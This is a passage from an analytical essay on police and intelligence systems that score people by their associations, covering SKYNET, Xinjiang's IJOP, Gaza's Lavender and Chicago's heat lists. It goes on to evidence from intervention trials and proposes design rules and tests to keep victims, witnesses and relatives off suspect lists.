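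The guide is an official document, but much less is public about how officers filled it in for each man. The Miami Herald reports the case of Mervin Jose Yamarte Fernandez, 29, whose sister recognised him in a video from the Salvadoran prison and said he should not be there. Her account cannot show which boxes an officer ticked. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, defended the process, telling reporters that officials used "a litany of criteria" (Aspen Public Radio, 2025), but a long list gives little protection if meeting two of them is enough.

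### What the courts have decided

In April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that people accused under the Act must get notice in time to challenge their removal in court. ASISTA's *Alien Enemies Act Alert* (2025), a briefing for immigration lawyers, warned that most would struggle to use this right because the government does not have to provide them with a lawyer. Techdirt's *Supreme Court Pumps The Brakes* (2025) recounts how the Court halted further removals overnight later that month, while officials were loading detainees onto buses bound for airports. In May the Court held that about 24 hours' notice, with no explanation of how to object, was too little.

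Those rulings concern the chance to contest a score and leave open whether eight points is good evidence of membership. On 13 August 2026, a federal appeals court dismissed the wider challenge to Trump's use of the Act without resolving it. ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026) reports that the court did so because the government had already deported the three plaintiffs. The government deported them without using the Act, according to Law360's *Full 5th Circ. Moots Challenge Of Trump's Use Of Enemies Act*.

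In September 2026, judges on another appeals panel seemed split over an order that the government help dozens of the deported men return, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants* (2026). The ACLU was also still arguing that officials should be held accountable for sending men to El Salvador in defiance of a judge's order.

### SKYNET and the journalist

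Diaz Ortiz could challenge his 21 points because the government had to show them to an immigration judge. Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, learned of his score from a leak. In 2015 The Intercept published National Security Agency slides, leaked by Edward Snowden, about SKYNET, a program that used a machine-learning model to search Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The model used data on where phones travelled, whom their users called and habits such as swapping SIM cards.

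One slide presented Zaidan as a high-scoring result and labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. His job is an obvious explanation for the score, since he had interviewed Osama bin Laden and travelled to meet militants. A reporter who covers an armed group may call the same people and visit the same cities as a courier who works for it.

The slides also show the problem of a low base rate. In a test, the best version of the model found half the known couriers while wrongly flagging 0.008 per cent of other phones. The agency had only seven known couriers to test with. Applied to the 55 million phones mentioned in the slides, that error rate would produce about 4,400 false positives. Even if Pakistan had 100 couriers and the model found 50 of them, almost 99 per cent of the phones it flagged would belong to people who were not couriers.

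The slides do not show that the United States attacked anyone because of a SKYNET score. Zaidan sued, saying he feared he was on a kill list, but a federal judge dismissed his claim in 2018, finding the link between SKYNET and such a list speculative.

### Phone calls from a sister

In Xinjiang, in north-western China, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine records on residents and flag people for investigation. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from the region's Aksu prefecture and concluded that the platform had flagged most of them for lawful behaviour. The recorded reasons included relationships with other people.

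One woman, whom the organisation called Ms. T, was on the list for "links to sensitive countries". Her entry recorded calls from a foreign number, and when researchers rang it, her sister answered. A relative's calls from abroad were enough to be listed as the reason for detention, without any points or threshold.

In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a separate set of leaked documents. One of them, an official bulletin, recorded that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and that officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training". Those totals cover every kind of alert, so they don't show how many people were detained for their relationships. China's embassy in London called the leaked documents fabricated, and the government described the camps as vocational training centres.

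### Lavender

The gravest allegations concern Israel's war in Gaza and rest on anonymous testimony. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on a system called Lavender, citing six intelligence officers. They described a machine-learning model that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The features reportedly included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses, which many people do in a war.

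According to the officers, the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved its use after staff checked a sample of several hundred and judged about 90 per cent of the identifications correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been marked wrongly. The officers said the people wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name. They also said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly checking that the person was male.

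Israel's military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The military's account and the officers' differ more over how far officers relied on the system than over what it contained, and only the military's records could settle that. The officers also described an error that could affect people with no personal connection to a militant. If a militant gave away his phone, its next owner could be given his score.

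## Is it ever justified to act on a person's associations?

Suppose someone has shot two of a man's friends. A social worker who visits him because of the shootings is acting on his associations, and so is a police officer who searches him because of them. Most people would accept the visit and object to the search, although the evidence about the man is the same. So the question is partly whether associations are fair evidence about someone, and partly what an agency may do to that person because of them.

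### Answering for other people's acts

The oldest objection is that people should answer only for what they do themselves, even when the statistics about their friends are accurate. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a woman who crashes at night while swerving to avoid a taxi. Six of the ten taxis on the road belonged to one company, so that company was probably to blame, but it seems wrong to make it pay on that evidence alone. A witness who saw the taxi's colour would change the case, because the taxi that caused the crash also caused what the witness saw, whereas the company would have had six taxis on the road whoever caused the crash.

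A co-arrest link is more like the company's share of the taxis. A man once arrested with a friend over cannabis has that link whether or not he later helps the friend shoot somebody, so it is poor evidence that he took part. This argument is weaker against forecasts, because nothing can be a trace of a crime that hasn't happened yet, not even a man's past robberies.

A second objection is that good behavior can't lower a score that depends on other people. Renée Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2022), accepts statistical prediction in principle but argues that people must be able to anticipate which facts will count against them and avoid those facts. Chicago's first model failed that test. A man's score rose when somebody killed a person he had once been arrested with, and all he could do was wait for the link to become too old to count. He could have chosen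 his friends more carefully, but he could hardly have known which of them would be killed. The objection also applies to some facts about the person being scored. Chicago's later model added points for being young and for having been shot, which nobody can avoid by obeying the law.

People also don't choose many of their ties. Benjamin Eidelson, in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), argues that respect for individuals means giving proper weight to how they have shaped their lives through their choices. On that view, joining a gang may count against someone, but having a brother who joined one should not. A co-arrest is harder to classify because it reflects both the man's choice of companion and an officer's decision about whom to arrest.

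Relatives often have no say over the data either. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) describes how one person's disclosures can expose another through social ties, similarities and differences. Network scores can combine social ties and similarities. A prisoner who names his sister as an emergency contact gives the police her name and number, and a model may then score her based on what happened to other people with similar links. She did not agree to either step, and her brother could not have agreed on her behalf.

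Barocas and Levy conclude that privacy is neither an individual choice nor an individual value. This makes consent a weak safeguard, but it doesn't mean agencies should never use what one person's records reveal about another. To protect a child who lives with a violent man, a social worker must be able to record that they live together.

### Does all prediction treat people this way?

In *We Are All Different* (2011), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. He rejects the idea that it means avoiding generalisations. Three robbery arrests raise the estimate of a man's risk only because of what other men with similar records went on to do.

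This is a good answer to the objection that using links is unfair merely because they are statistical. But it counts against Chicago's first model, which used almost none of the information on file about the person it was scoring. And if links add little once a model has the person's own record, the case for using them is much weaker.

Heller and colleagues tested this by rebuilding their Chicago model without some of the information. They then counted how many future shooting victims were among the 4,244 people with the highest scores.

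| Information the model used | Future victims found |
|---|---|
| Everything | 486 |
| Everything except contacts' records | Almost the same |
| Everything except the person's own arrests | 432 |
| Neither the person's arrests nor contacts' records | 383 |

Contacts' records helped the model find 49 more victims when it had no data on people's own arrests, but made almost no difference when it had that data. Some overlap between contacts' records and people's own arrests is inevitable, because a co-arrest is also one of the person's own arrests.

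This result may be compatible with Green and colleagues' finding that contacts improved predictions by half. They had added contacts to facts such as age and neighbourhood, and contacts may well improve predictions based on those facts while adding little to an arrest history. Heller and colleagues also point out that the earlier model used co-arrests that had not yet happened on the date of the prediction, and that it was tested on the data used to build it. Police could not have used it as a forecast in that form.

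### Who would go without help?

Links should matter most for people with little or nothing on file. The Cato Institute's *More data more problems* quotes Andrew Papachristos, the sociologist behind much of the co-arrest research, as saying that someone who has never been shot or arrested is still in more danger if their friends have been shot. An agency that ignores links might never offer that person help.

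Neither of the two large Chicago studies properly tested scoring on people with no arrests. Green and colleagues included only people who had been arrested. Heller and colleagues scored people without an arrest only if they had reported being a victim at least twice. Removing arrests from the records of people who have them, as in the table, does not test the model on people who have none.

When a list is used to offer help, it can also be unfair to the people it leaves out, for reasons that have little to do with links. The model's predictions were accurate on average for Black people, whose predicted risk was 2.2 times that of other groups, and somewhat overestimated the danger to Hispanic men with high scores. But a programme that took the 4,244 highest scorers would help almost no women, perhaps because police records don't reliably show who will be shot by a partner.

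### The price of a mistake

Of the 500 people with the highest scores, 417 were not shot. If an agency offers all 500 a place on a support programme, those 417 get help they needed less than the agency thought, and somebody else may miss out. The burden falls on the 417 themselves if officers stop and search all 500 instead.

Heller and colleagues worked out how much an agency could spend on support before the mistakes made it a bad bargain. They put the cost to society of one gunshot injury at about $2.3 million, based on a survey that asked Americans how much they would pay to prevent such injuries. A programme that halved the risk for the top 500 would break even at:

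(83 victims × $2.3 million × ½) ÷ 500 people = about $190,900 per person

The sum already includes the money spent on the 417. It doesn't apply to police stops, where the person stopped can lose their liberty and their trust in the police. The model also doesn't show whom to stop. Heller and colleagues write that their results give no basis for treating the risk of being shot and the risk of shooting someone as interchangeable.

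An offer of help can still stigmatise people or put them in danger, as Robert McDaniel says happened after Chicago police visited him with one. The argument that mistakes do little harm therefore applies only when the person can refuse the offer without consequences and the visitor is someone whose presence won't make them look like an informer. This excludes an offer that comes with a warning from a police commander.

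### Does the help work?

The best evidence on support guided by predictions comes from READI Chicago. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, randomly assigned 2,456 men in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods either to a control group or to an offer of 18 months of paid work and group therapy. In the therapy, the men practised responding to dangerous situations without violence. An algorithm chose some of the men, outreach workers chose others, and a smaller group came from prison and jail.

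The men faced extreme danger. Over 20 months there were 11 shooting or homicide victimisations for every 100 men in the control group. Just over half of the men offered a place took part. The table compares them with similar men in the control group, and the p-values for the individual outcomes allow for the number of tests:

| Outcome after 20 months | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index of serious violence (main outcome) | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.26 |
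| Arrests for shootings and homicides | 65% lower | 0.13 |
| Being shot or killed | 12% lower | 0.8 |
| Arrests for other serious violence | 11% higher | 0.7 |

The trial did not show that the programme reduced serious violence overall. It may have been too small to detect a modest effect, because the pandemic ended recruitment at about four-fifths of the planned number. When the researchers weighted each crime by its cost to society, which gives shootings and killings far more weight, they estimated that the programme saved between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant (p = 0.03), at least four times its cost.

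The results were much better for the men outreach workers had chosen, a group the researchers had planned to analyse separately. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 per cent (p = 0.03), and the number of times they were shot or killed fell by 43 per cent (p = 0.08). The improvement was concentrated among those the algorithm also rated as high-risk. This suggests that a score may be more useful alongside the judgement of someone who knows the neighbourhood than in place of it.

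READI's model had over 1,400 features built from arrest and victimisation records. The closely related model that Heller and colleagues tested included contacts' records, so READI's may have too. But the trial compared men who got an offer with men who didn't, so it cannot show whether contacts' records helped to find the right people.

Like Chicago's police list, the model also merged two outcomes into one label, predicting whether someone would be the victim of a violent gun crime or be arrested for one. Bhatt and colleagues were uneasy about using arrests, but thought police bias would do fairly little harm when the result was a job offer. About 91 per cent of the events the model predicted were victimisations. The researchers never gave the scores to the police.

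They also gave outreach workers only information that was already public, such as names, mugshots and the places of recent arrests. This protected people's privacy, but it required excluding anyone without an adult arrest since 2014, so the algorithm could not refer a man who had been shot twice but never arrested.

Even this kind of help carried some danger. Organisers banned mobile phones at the worksites so that nobody could tell a participant's rivals where to find him.

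The evidence for a similar Chicago programme, CRED, is weaker. Northwestern University's *Chicago community violence intervention program shown to reduce gun violence* (2023) reports that people who completed the programme were over 73 per cent less likely than non-participants to be arrested for a violent crime within two years of enrolling. But people who stay in a programme for 24 months may already be more determined to change than those who don't. A later review, in *Gun Violence Exposure and the Perceived Need to Carry a Firearm*, describes what appears to be the same evaluation and adds that taking part was not associated with a lower risk of being shot.

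### Warning the whole group

Focused deterrence acts on association more openly. In the version aimed at gangs, police and community leaders tell members that if one of them shoots somebody, the police will crack down on the whole group. They also offer help to anyone who wants to leave. The threat gives members a reason to restrain each other, but a member may face closer police attention for something another member did.

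Braga, Weisburd and Turchan (2018) reviewed 24 evaluations of focused deterrence programmes in *Focused Deterrence Strategies and Crime Control* and found a moderate reduction in crime overall. None was a randomised trial, and because the programmes combine threats with help, it is hard to tell which part worked. Some programmes now draw networks around particular people to decide whom to include, but Papachristos and Sierra-Arévalo note that interventions based on network analysis have had few formal evaluations. The review therefore supports focused deterrence in general more than it supports choosing people by their links.

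If threatening a whole group does prevent killings, that is a serious argument for doing so. The threat is easier to justify when it is aimed at people who joined the group and got a clear warning than when it is aimed at a member's cousin who appears in the group's network because the two once shared a car.

### What police contact does to people

Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues (2023), in *Police stops to reduce crime*, reviewed 40 studies of police stopping pedestrians. Crime was 13 per cent lower in areas with more stops than in comparison areas, and 7 per cent lower in places nearby. For the people whom police stopped, the associations were mostly bad:

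- 46 per cent higher odds of a mental health problem
- 36 per cent higher odds of a physical health problem
- more negative attitudes towards the police
- more self-reported crime and delinquency, by about 15 per cent

If 10 in every 100 people would ordinarily have a mental health problem, 46 per cent higher odds would mean about 14 in 100. The difference in mental health was larger for young people.

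These figures don't prove that the stops caused the harm. Only one of the 40 studies was a randomised trial, and it measured crime. The studies of individuals often could not establish whether the stop came before the problem, and officers may be more likely to stop a teenager who is already in trouble. The evidence that stops reduce crime is also uncertain. Petersen and colleagues report that other methods, such as concentrating patrols on small high-crime areas, have larger effects without the same signs of harm.

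In *The criminogenic and psychological effects of police stops on adolescent black and Latino boys*, Del Toro and colleagues (2019) addressed the question of timing by surveying the same boys four times. Those whom police had stopped reported more law-breaking 6, 12 and 18 months later, even after the researchers allowed for earlier delinquency. Psychological distress accounted for part of the difference. This is better evidence that stops can make boys more likely to offend, but the study was not an experiment. A boy who starts spending time with older friends, for example, might get stopped more and break the law more for that reason.

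Police stops are also linked to worse health and schooling among teenagers. *Police stops and adolescent sleep problems* (Jackson and Testa, 2022) found that British teenagers who had been stopped slept less and woke more often, including those the police had not arrested. *Neighborhood influences on the development of self-regulation among children of color*, a review of research on children in poor neighbourhoods, cites evidence that teenagers stopped by police have more psychological distress, which in turn predicts lower grades. Both findings are correlations, so they do not establish that the stops caused these problems.

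Relatives may suffer too. According to *The Relationship between Youth Police Stops and Depression among Fathers*, 24 per cent of fathers whose children had been stopped by police were depressed, compared with 9 per cent of other fathers. But the fathers of stopped children were also more likely to have been depressed in the past (20 per cent against 12) and to have been in prison (61 per cent against 41), so the stops probably don't explain the whole gap.

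Police contact may also drive people away from services meant to help them. In *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), Brayne found that Americans who had been stopped, arrested or imprisoned were less likely to deal with institutions that keep formal records, such as hospitals, banks and schools. They were no less likely to take part in religious or community groups, so they had not withdrawn from public life altogether. Brayne could not prove that police contact was the cause. If it was, stopping people because of their associations would make likely victims harder to reach.

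Researchers dispute whether police violence makes people less likely to report crime. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) estimated that people in Milwaukee made about 22,000 fewer emergency calls after news broke that police had beaten an unarmed man. Michael Zoorob's 2020 reanalysis challenged that conclusion. The study also concerned a notorious beating rather than ordinary stops.

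None of these studies looked separately at people whom police stopped because of their associations. A stop seems likely to harm a bystander at least as much as a suspect, and stopping a bystander is less likely to prevent a crime.

### What Papachristos wanted

According to the Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot*, Chicago's police considered their list consistent with Papachristos's findings. But the Cato Institute reports that he distanced himself from how the police were using the list, because his research identified potential victims and did not predict who would shoot somebody. The headline of his July 2016 Chicago Tribune article was a question about whether the police would treat the people on the list "as offenders or as potential victims".

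Papachristos wanted police to keep using networks. In their guide, he and Sierra-Arévalo recommend that police work with social workers, trauma specialists and outreach workers to reach people in high-risk networks. They also want enforcement to concentrate on the few people whose recorded behaviour drives the violence, which they argue would spare everyone else unnecessary police contact.

An example from Stockton, California, shows why it matters to keep those two uses apart. Analysts started with two gang members and mapped everyone within two steps of them in the co-arrest records. They found 42 other people, none of whom the police had identified as gang members. One of the 42 had more links than one of the gang members, and removing that person would have disconnected much of the network. An outreach worker might see someone who could pass on an offer of help, while a detective might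 see a gang leader the police had missed, and the map cannot show which of them is right.

Papachristos also objected to Chicago's secrecy. He argues in Bryan's *CPD's 'Heat List' Should Be More Transparent, Police Researcher Says* that nobody will know what works until the police publish how people get on the list and what officers do with the information. Publishing this would let researchers check the programme, but it would not by itself help someone listed by mistake, and Papachristos told Upturn that it is far easier to put someone on a hot list than to get them off it.

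## Which design rules would protect bystanders?

Names are hard to remove from a list, so the best protection for bystanders is a design that keeps them off it. Most of the ways bystanders get listed begin with a design choice, such as counting a shooting victim as a correct prediction or storing a link without recording who did what. Seven rules would change those choices. Nobody appears to have tried all seven on a working police list, so the evidence for them comes from arithmetic, retrained models and the failures of past lists.

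### Two scores instead of one

An agency that wants to know who may get shot and who may shoot should predict the two separately. If one label covers both, a model that flags a future victim is counted as having found a dangerous person. A merged label also hides how the same link can relate differently to each outcome. In the University of Cambridge's figures for Cambridgeshire, having more co-suspects was associated with a much larger rise in violent offending than in victimisation.

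The main drawback is that an offending model is much harder to build, because police records are fairly reliable on who was shot but not on who fired. Setchi and colleagues counted only convictions, which avoids treating an arrest as guilt but misses unsolved crimes. Convictions for serious violence are also rare. The researchers followed people for nine years to find enough of them, and only 4.2 per cent had one. An agency that follows this rule may end up with a usable victim score but no offender score it can trust.

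Separate models for victims and offenders don't protect bystanders if detectives can see both scores. Detectives would have a reason to check the victim scores, because Heller and colleagues found that the people at highest risk of being shot were also at higher risk of arrest for a shooting. According to Chicago's police, officers there used the first list to look for suspects. An agency should therefore use victim scores only to offer help, and investigators should have no access to them.

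READI Chicago shows that a programme can use risk scores to offer help without sharing them with the police. Its organisers planned the approach with people who lived in the affected neighbourhoods. The drawbacks are that police may lose a lead and that somebody outside the police needs the money and staff to offer the help. The trial of the programme didn't test the restriction on sharing scores, so it doesn't show how many people the restriction protected.

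### Recording who did what

The next rule is to keep each person's role on every link. For the invented shooting used earlier to explain score propagation, in which D shot V, the table of links would look like this:

| First person | Role | Second person | Role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Suspect | V | Victim | Shooting report |
| D | Suspect | W | Witness | Shooting report |
| V | Victim | W | Witness | Shooting report |
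| V | Relative | S | Relative | Shared address |
| D | Suspect | F | Suspect | Cannabis arrest |

A network model must record roles such as victim or suspect on each link, not on the person, because one person can have several roles. A file that allowed only one role per person would be wrong some of the time about every young victim in Cambridgeshire who had also been a suspect.

Dempsey, in the primer for the West Midlands police ethics committee, similarly asks for software that shows investigators what each link is, where it came from and whether the computer inferred it. Staff should then review the nature of every connection as a matter of procedure. The people running each project should also agree beforehand whether to use data on witnesses and victims as well as suspects. In one of Dempsey's examples of unchecked links, a system delivered to a client in Turkey produced huge networks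 of people called Mohammed, or a variant of it, until its designers stopped using names as links.

Recording each person's role takes staff time, and old records may not include it. An officer can also get a role wrong, for example by listing a victim who fought back as a suspect. Role labels protect bystanders only if the scoring rule uses them.

### The six people again

The third rule uses the labels to exclude victim, witness, family and household links from any score for offending. In the example, that removes four of the five links and leaves only the one between D and F. The averaging rule then gives these scores:

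| Version | F | W | V | S | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five links | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Co-arrest link only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Co-arrest link only, plus 0.1 for each robbery arrest | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The scores of the witness, the victim and the victim's sister all fall to 0. F, whom police once arrested with D over cannabis, stays at 0.50 and still ranks above U, who has two robbery arrests. No filter based on roles will remove F's link to D, because it is accurately labelled as a link between two suspects. But the link doesn't show whether F had any part in the shooting.

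F may even look worse than before, because F used to be one of four people with a score from D's conviction and is now the only one. Dempsey warns that narrowing the data to violent offenders, for example, concentrates the network, which could count more heavily against anyone innocently connected to it.

An agency would probably lose little by following this rule. If two brothers rob shops together and police arrest them both, their co-arrest link remains. The score would miss only relatives whose joint offending police never recorded. There is little evidence of what else the agency would lose. Setchi and colleagues left out police data recorded by address, so their study cannot show whether those data would have improved the predictions.

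### How far and how old

A limit on how many links a search can follow from a suspect keeps it from reaching people who may never have met the suspect. If the calculation in the example uses all five links but stops one step from D, S scores 0, while V still scores 0.17, W 0.25 and F 0.50. The limit protects only the sister, so it cannot replace the rule on roles.

Dempsey reasons that a direct connection is clearly relevant, but that beyond it the existence of a real relationship becomes "increasingly inferential". The primer cites Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, which suggested that a chain of about six acquaintances can connect almost any two people. Dempsey therefore asks for additional evidence, such as a phone call between the two people or a report that places them together, before an investigator treats an indirect contact as an associate.

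The primer doesn't settle whether an agency should ban longer chains or leave them to investigators, and it describes a case that counts against a ban. Analysts used up to four levels of connection to help explain why two previously peaceful gangs had gone to war. An agency could allow such maps for understanding a feud but forbid using them to raise anyone's score.

Links should also expire. Green and colleagues' Chicago study suggests that the danger to a victim's contacts fades within a few months of the shooting. But it doesn't show how long a co-arrest stays relevant, and its links covered eight years, so any expiry date would be partly a guess.

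An expiry rule has to reduce the score that a link passes on as the link ages, or delete the link. Giving older links less weight in the average would not lower F's score, because D is his only neighbour and the average of one score is that score, whatever its weight. Expiry also works only if someone reruns the calculation, which Chicago's police did not do for more than two years.

Deleting an old link from the file may not be enough if a model has already learned from it. Kose, Mateos and Shen (2025), in *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs*, describe a way to correct the model's weights in a single step. The corrected model is statistically close to one retrained without the deleted data, and the correction is 10 to 20 times faster than retraining. Their guarantee of closeness covers fairly simple models. *FairGU* (2026) warns that removing people from a model trained to be fair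 can bring bias back, because its designers tuned the fairness correction to the original data.

### Something the person did

F needs a different protection, a rule that nobody goes on a list of suspected offenders without evidence of their own conduct. The rule is a requirement separate from the score, because enough links could outweigh a lack of such evidence if it were only another input. If the rule requires recent evidence of violence, F's cannabis arrest does not count and he stays off the list with a score of 0.50. U's robbery arrests would qualify if they were recent, though he could still dispute them.

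The agency has to define conduct carefully. In Los Angeles, stops for jaywalking added points to a person's score. If any police contact met the conduct requirement, officers could meet it themselves by stopping someone. Being a victim must not count as conduct either.

There are partial precedents. Setchi and colleagues report that West Midlands Police have been testing a score for the harm associated with a person's current offending, which the force calculates only for people with at least one charge. Boston's current gang rule requires reasonable suspicion that the person took part in a group's crimes. Neither example shows how many bystanders the requirement excludes.

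The rule will miss some dangerous people. A teenager with no record but several links to organised crime could not go on the list, even if they were about to stab someone. A youth worker could still offer help because of those links. The loss may be modest overall, because Campana and Giovannetti (2020) found in *Predicting Violence in Merseyside* that a person's own record predicts violence better than their links do.

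### Three tests before using a list

An agency can check whether its rules work by comparing errors across roles, deleting links one at a time, and measuring how much links add to accuracy.

Finding error rates by role means sorting people by how they appeared in the files before the prediction: only as suspects, only as victims, only as witnesses, or in several roles. The error rate for each group is the share wrongly flagged among those for whom the predicted event did not happen. Suppose a list of predicted shooters wrongly flags 300 of 10,000 people who never shoot anyone, a rate of 3 per cent. If 4,000 of them had appeared only as victims and the list flagged 240 of those, the overall rate would not show that the rate was 6 per cent for victims and 1 per cent for the other 6,000 people.

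Heller and colleagues report results by race, gender and age. Setchi and colleagues compared false positive rates for five ethnic groups and found no difference beyond the margin of error after allowing for differences in offending rates and characteristics such as age. They also checked gender and age. Neither study reports error rates by role, nor do the published evaluations of the Chicago and London lists. The London review came closest by reporting how likely victims were to be listed, but it did not establish which listings were mistakes.

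The second test checks whether a single link put someone on the list. Analysts delete each of the person's links in turn, recalculate the score, and note whether it falls below the cut-off. With all five links in the example and a cut-off of 0.20, F, W and V are all on the list. Deleting each person's own link to D lowers F's score from 0.50 to 0, W's from 0.31 to 0.10 and V's from 0.24 to 0.08, so each of them is on the list because of that one link. Deleting W's link to V would raise W's score to 0.50, because V's lower score would no longer bring down the average.

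Duplicate records can make this test fail. If an arrest report and an intelligence log of the same event both link F to D, deleting only one changes nothing, so analysts should delete all records of an event together. The test is also easier to explain when the model is small, and a small model can predict nearly as well as a large one. With only ten of its 1,411 features, Heller and colleagues' model found 464 future victims among the 4,244 highest scorers, compared with 486 for the full version.

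The third test compares the model's accuracy with and without link data, and analysts should retrain the model without the links to run it. A common shortcut is to scramble the link data in a finished model and measure how much accuracy falls. This can mislead, Heller and colleagues explain, because two features may carry nearly the same information. If the model relies on one of them, scrambling it lowers accuracy a lot, even though a retrained model could have used the other. Heller and colleagues also trained and tested their model on different periods. If analysts split people at random, one of two men who commit crimes together could end up in the training data and the other in the test data, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

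Their retrained model found almost as many future shooting victims without contacts' records. For offending, the Merseyside study gives a rough comparison. Campana and Giovannetti used police records from 2015 and 2016 to predict who would commit violence with injury between January 2017 and October 2018:

| Information used | Increase in odds from own past violence | Increase in odds from associates' violence | Fit (pseudo R²) |
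|---|---|---|---|
| Own past violence | 137% | – | 0.0241 |
| Own past violence and associates' violence | 123% | 28% | 0.0257 |

Pseudo R² measures how well a model fits the data, and a higher value means a better fit. When Campana and Giovannetti left out the person's own past violence, having a violent associate raised the odds of future violence by 61 per cent, so more than half of the apparent effect of associates overlapped with the person's own record. They conclude that associates' behaviour adds to the explanation of future violence, which is correct, but it improves the fit very little.

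The study's 9,206 people appear to be 2,004 people who later committed violence and their 7,202 co-offenders. This is an unusual comparison group, so the results are weaker evidence of how links would perform across everyone in police files. The study also measured how well the models fit the data used to build them. A police force that is considering links for an offender score would need to repeat the test on its own data and on a later period.

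### Fairness methods for graphs

Graph neural networks learn from the records of a person's neighbours, and computer scientists have developed many ways to stop them from treating groups differently. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-step method for weakening the links most likely to spread information about race, gender or another protected trait.

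First, it flags a link if both people belong to the same group and either one of them has an unusually large number of links or they share a neighbour:

flagged = same group AND (well-connected person OR shared neighbour)

Second, it weakens the flagged links each time information passes along them. With probability p the link's weight becomes 0, and otherwise it becomes γ, a number below 1. Other links keep a weight of 1. In outline:

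new record = f(own record + sum of weight × neighbour's information)

Third, training penalises the model for giving the groups different average scores:

total loss = prediction error + λ × |average score in group 0 − average score in group 1|

A larger λ makes the penalty stricter. The model needs to know people's groups during training but not when it scores them later.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on five datasets and then removed parts of it to see which mattered. The table shows the gap between groups in the share of people who got a positive prediction, in percentage points:

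| Data (groups compared) | Full method | Filter, no penalty | Penalty, no filter | Penalty, random links weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball players (nationality) | 2.29 | 6.54 | 9.20 | 7.43 |
| German bank clients (gender) | 3.12 | 4.47 | 1.74 | 2.12 |
| Credit card users (age) | 1.48 | 8.91 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| US census incomes (race) | 3.38 | 21.84 | 2.88 | 3.25 |
| Slovak social network (region) | 1.11 | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.06 |

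Lu and colleagues credit the targeted filter for the gains, but their results clearly support this only for the basketball players, the smallest dataset, with 403 people. On the other four datasets, weakening the same number of links at random worked about as well. On the credit and income data, nearly all of the gains came from the penalty, which also lowered accuracy on the income data from 76.3 to 74.6 per cent.

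Researchers also disagree about which links to weaken. Lu and colleagues weaken links within a group, while *FnRGNN* (2025), a method for predicting amounts instead of categories, weakens links between groups. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) observes that most existing methods try to discard everything related to the protected trait. If a person's neighbourhood is related to both race and danger, discarding it also removes some useful information.

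These methods would do little for a victim's sister. If all six people in the example belonged to the same group and the filter counted anyone with more than the median number of links as well connected, it would flag all five links, treating F's co-arrest and the sister's shared address alike. Replacing race with role would not solve the problem, because the penalty would push victims' and suspects' average scores together, which makes no sense for an offender score. A penalty for differences in false positive rates between roles would suit the purpose better, but Lu and colleagues did not test one.

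### When deleting a link changes little

Deleting a link removes its effect only if nothing else in the file carries the same information. Suppose the police delete the link between V and S but keep a column that counts violent incidents at each person's address. If D shot V at the home V shares with S, the sister's row still records one violent incident, and a model can raise her score without the link.

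The large gap that remained in the income data may have a similar cause. The links there join people with similar records, so weakening them leaves much of the same information in the records. With the settings Lu and colleagues tried, flagged links kept between about half and four-fifths of their strength on average, so the result doesn't directly test deleting them. But Kose and colleagues also attribute bias in such models to the interaction between features and links. Removing bias from the features alone doesn't work either, according to *Towards Fair Graph Prompting* (2025), because the links can still amplify whatever bias is left.

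Analysts can test separately whether a gap between groups comes from people's features or from the links between them. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025) uses one version of the data with no links and another in which everyone has identical features, so only the links differ. If the gap persists without links, deleting links will not close it.

Designers can also search for proxies directly. Setchi and colleagues checked their features for proxies for ethnicity and found no strong correlations. That check is useful, but several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. A stricter test would be to train a second model to predict, from the remaining columns, who lives with a victim. If its predictions are accurate, those columns still contain the household link.

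None of the rules corrects for uneven policing, because the extra co-arrests and offences that officers record in a heavily policed neighbourhood will pass every filter.

| Rule | What it blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Predict victimisation and offending separately | Counting future victims as successfully identified threats | Police lack reliable data on who commits shootings |
| Keep each person's role on every link | Treating everyone in a crime report alike | Staff time, and gaps in old records |
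| Exclude victim, witness, family and household links from offender scores | Points for suffering a crime, seeing one or living with someone | Misses relatives whose joint offending police never recorded |
| Limit the degree of links | Searches that spread to strangers | Can hide the wider pattern of a feud |
| Let links expire | Old associations that count for ever | Regular recalculation, and sometimes retraining |
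| Require own-conduct evidence before listing | Listing people for their links or for repeated stops | Misses dangerous people with no record |
| Use victim scores only to offer help, and close them to investigators | Treating likely victims as suspects | Police may lose leads, and others must deliver the help |

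## Which laws and oversight bodies have protected bystanders?

A police force can ignore all seven design rules unless a law or an outside body makes it follow them. European law partly requires two of them, recording each person's role and having evidence of that person's own conduct. American law limits what officers may do to someone because of their associates more than it limits who goes on a list.

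### Roles in European police files

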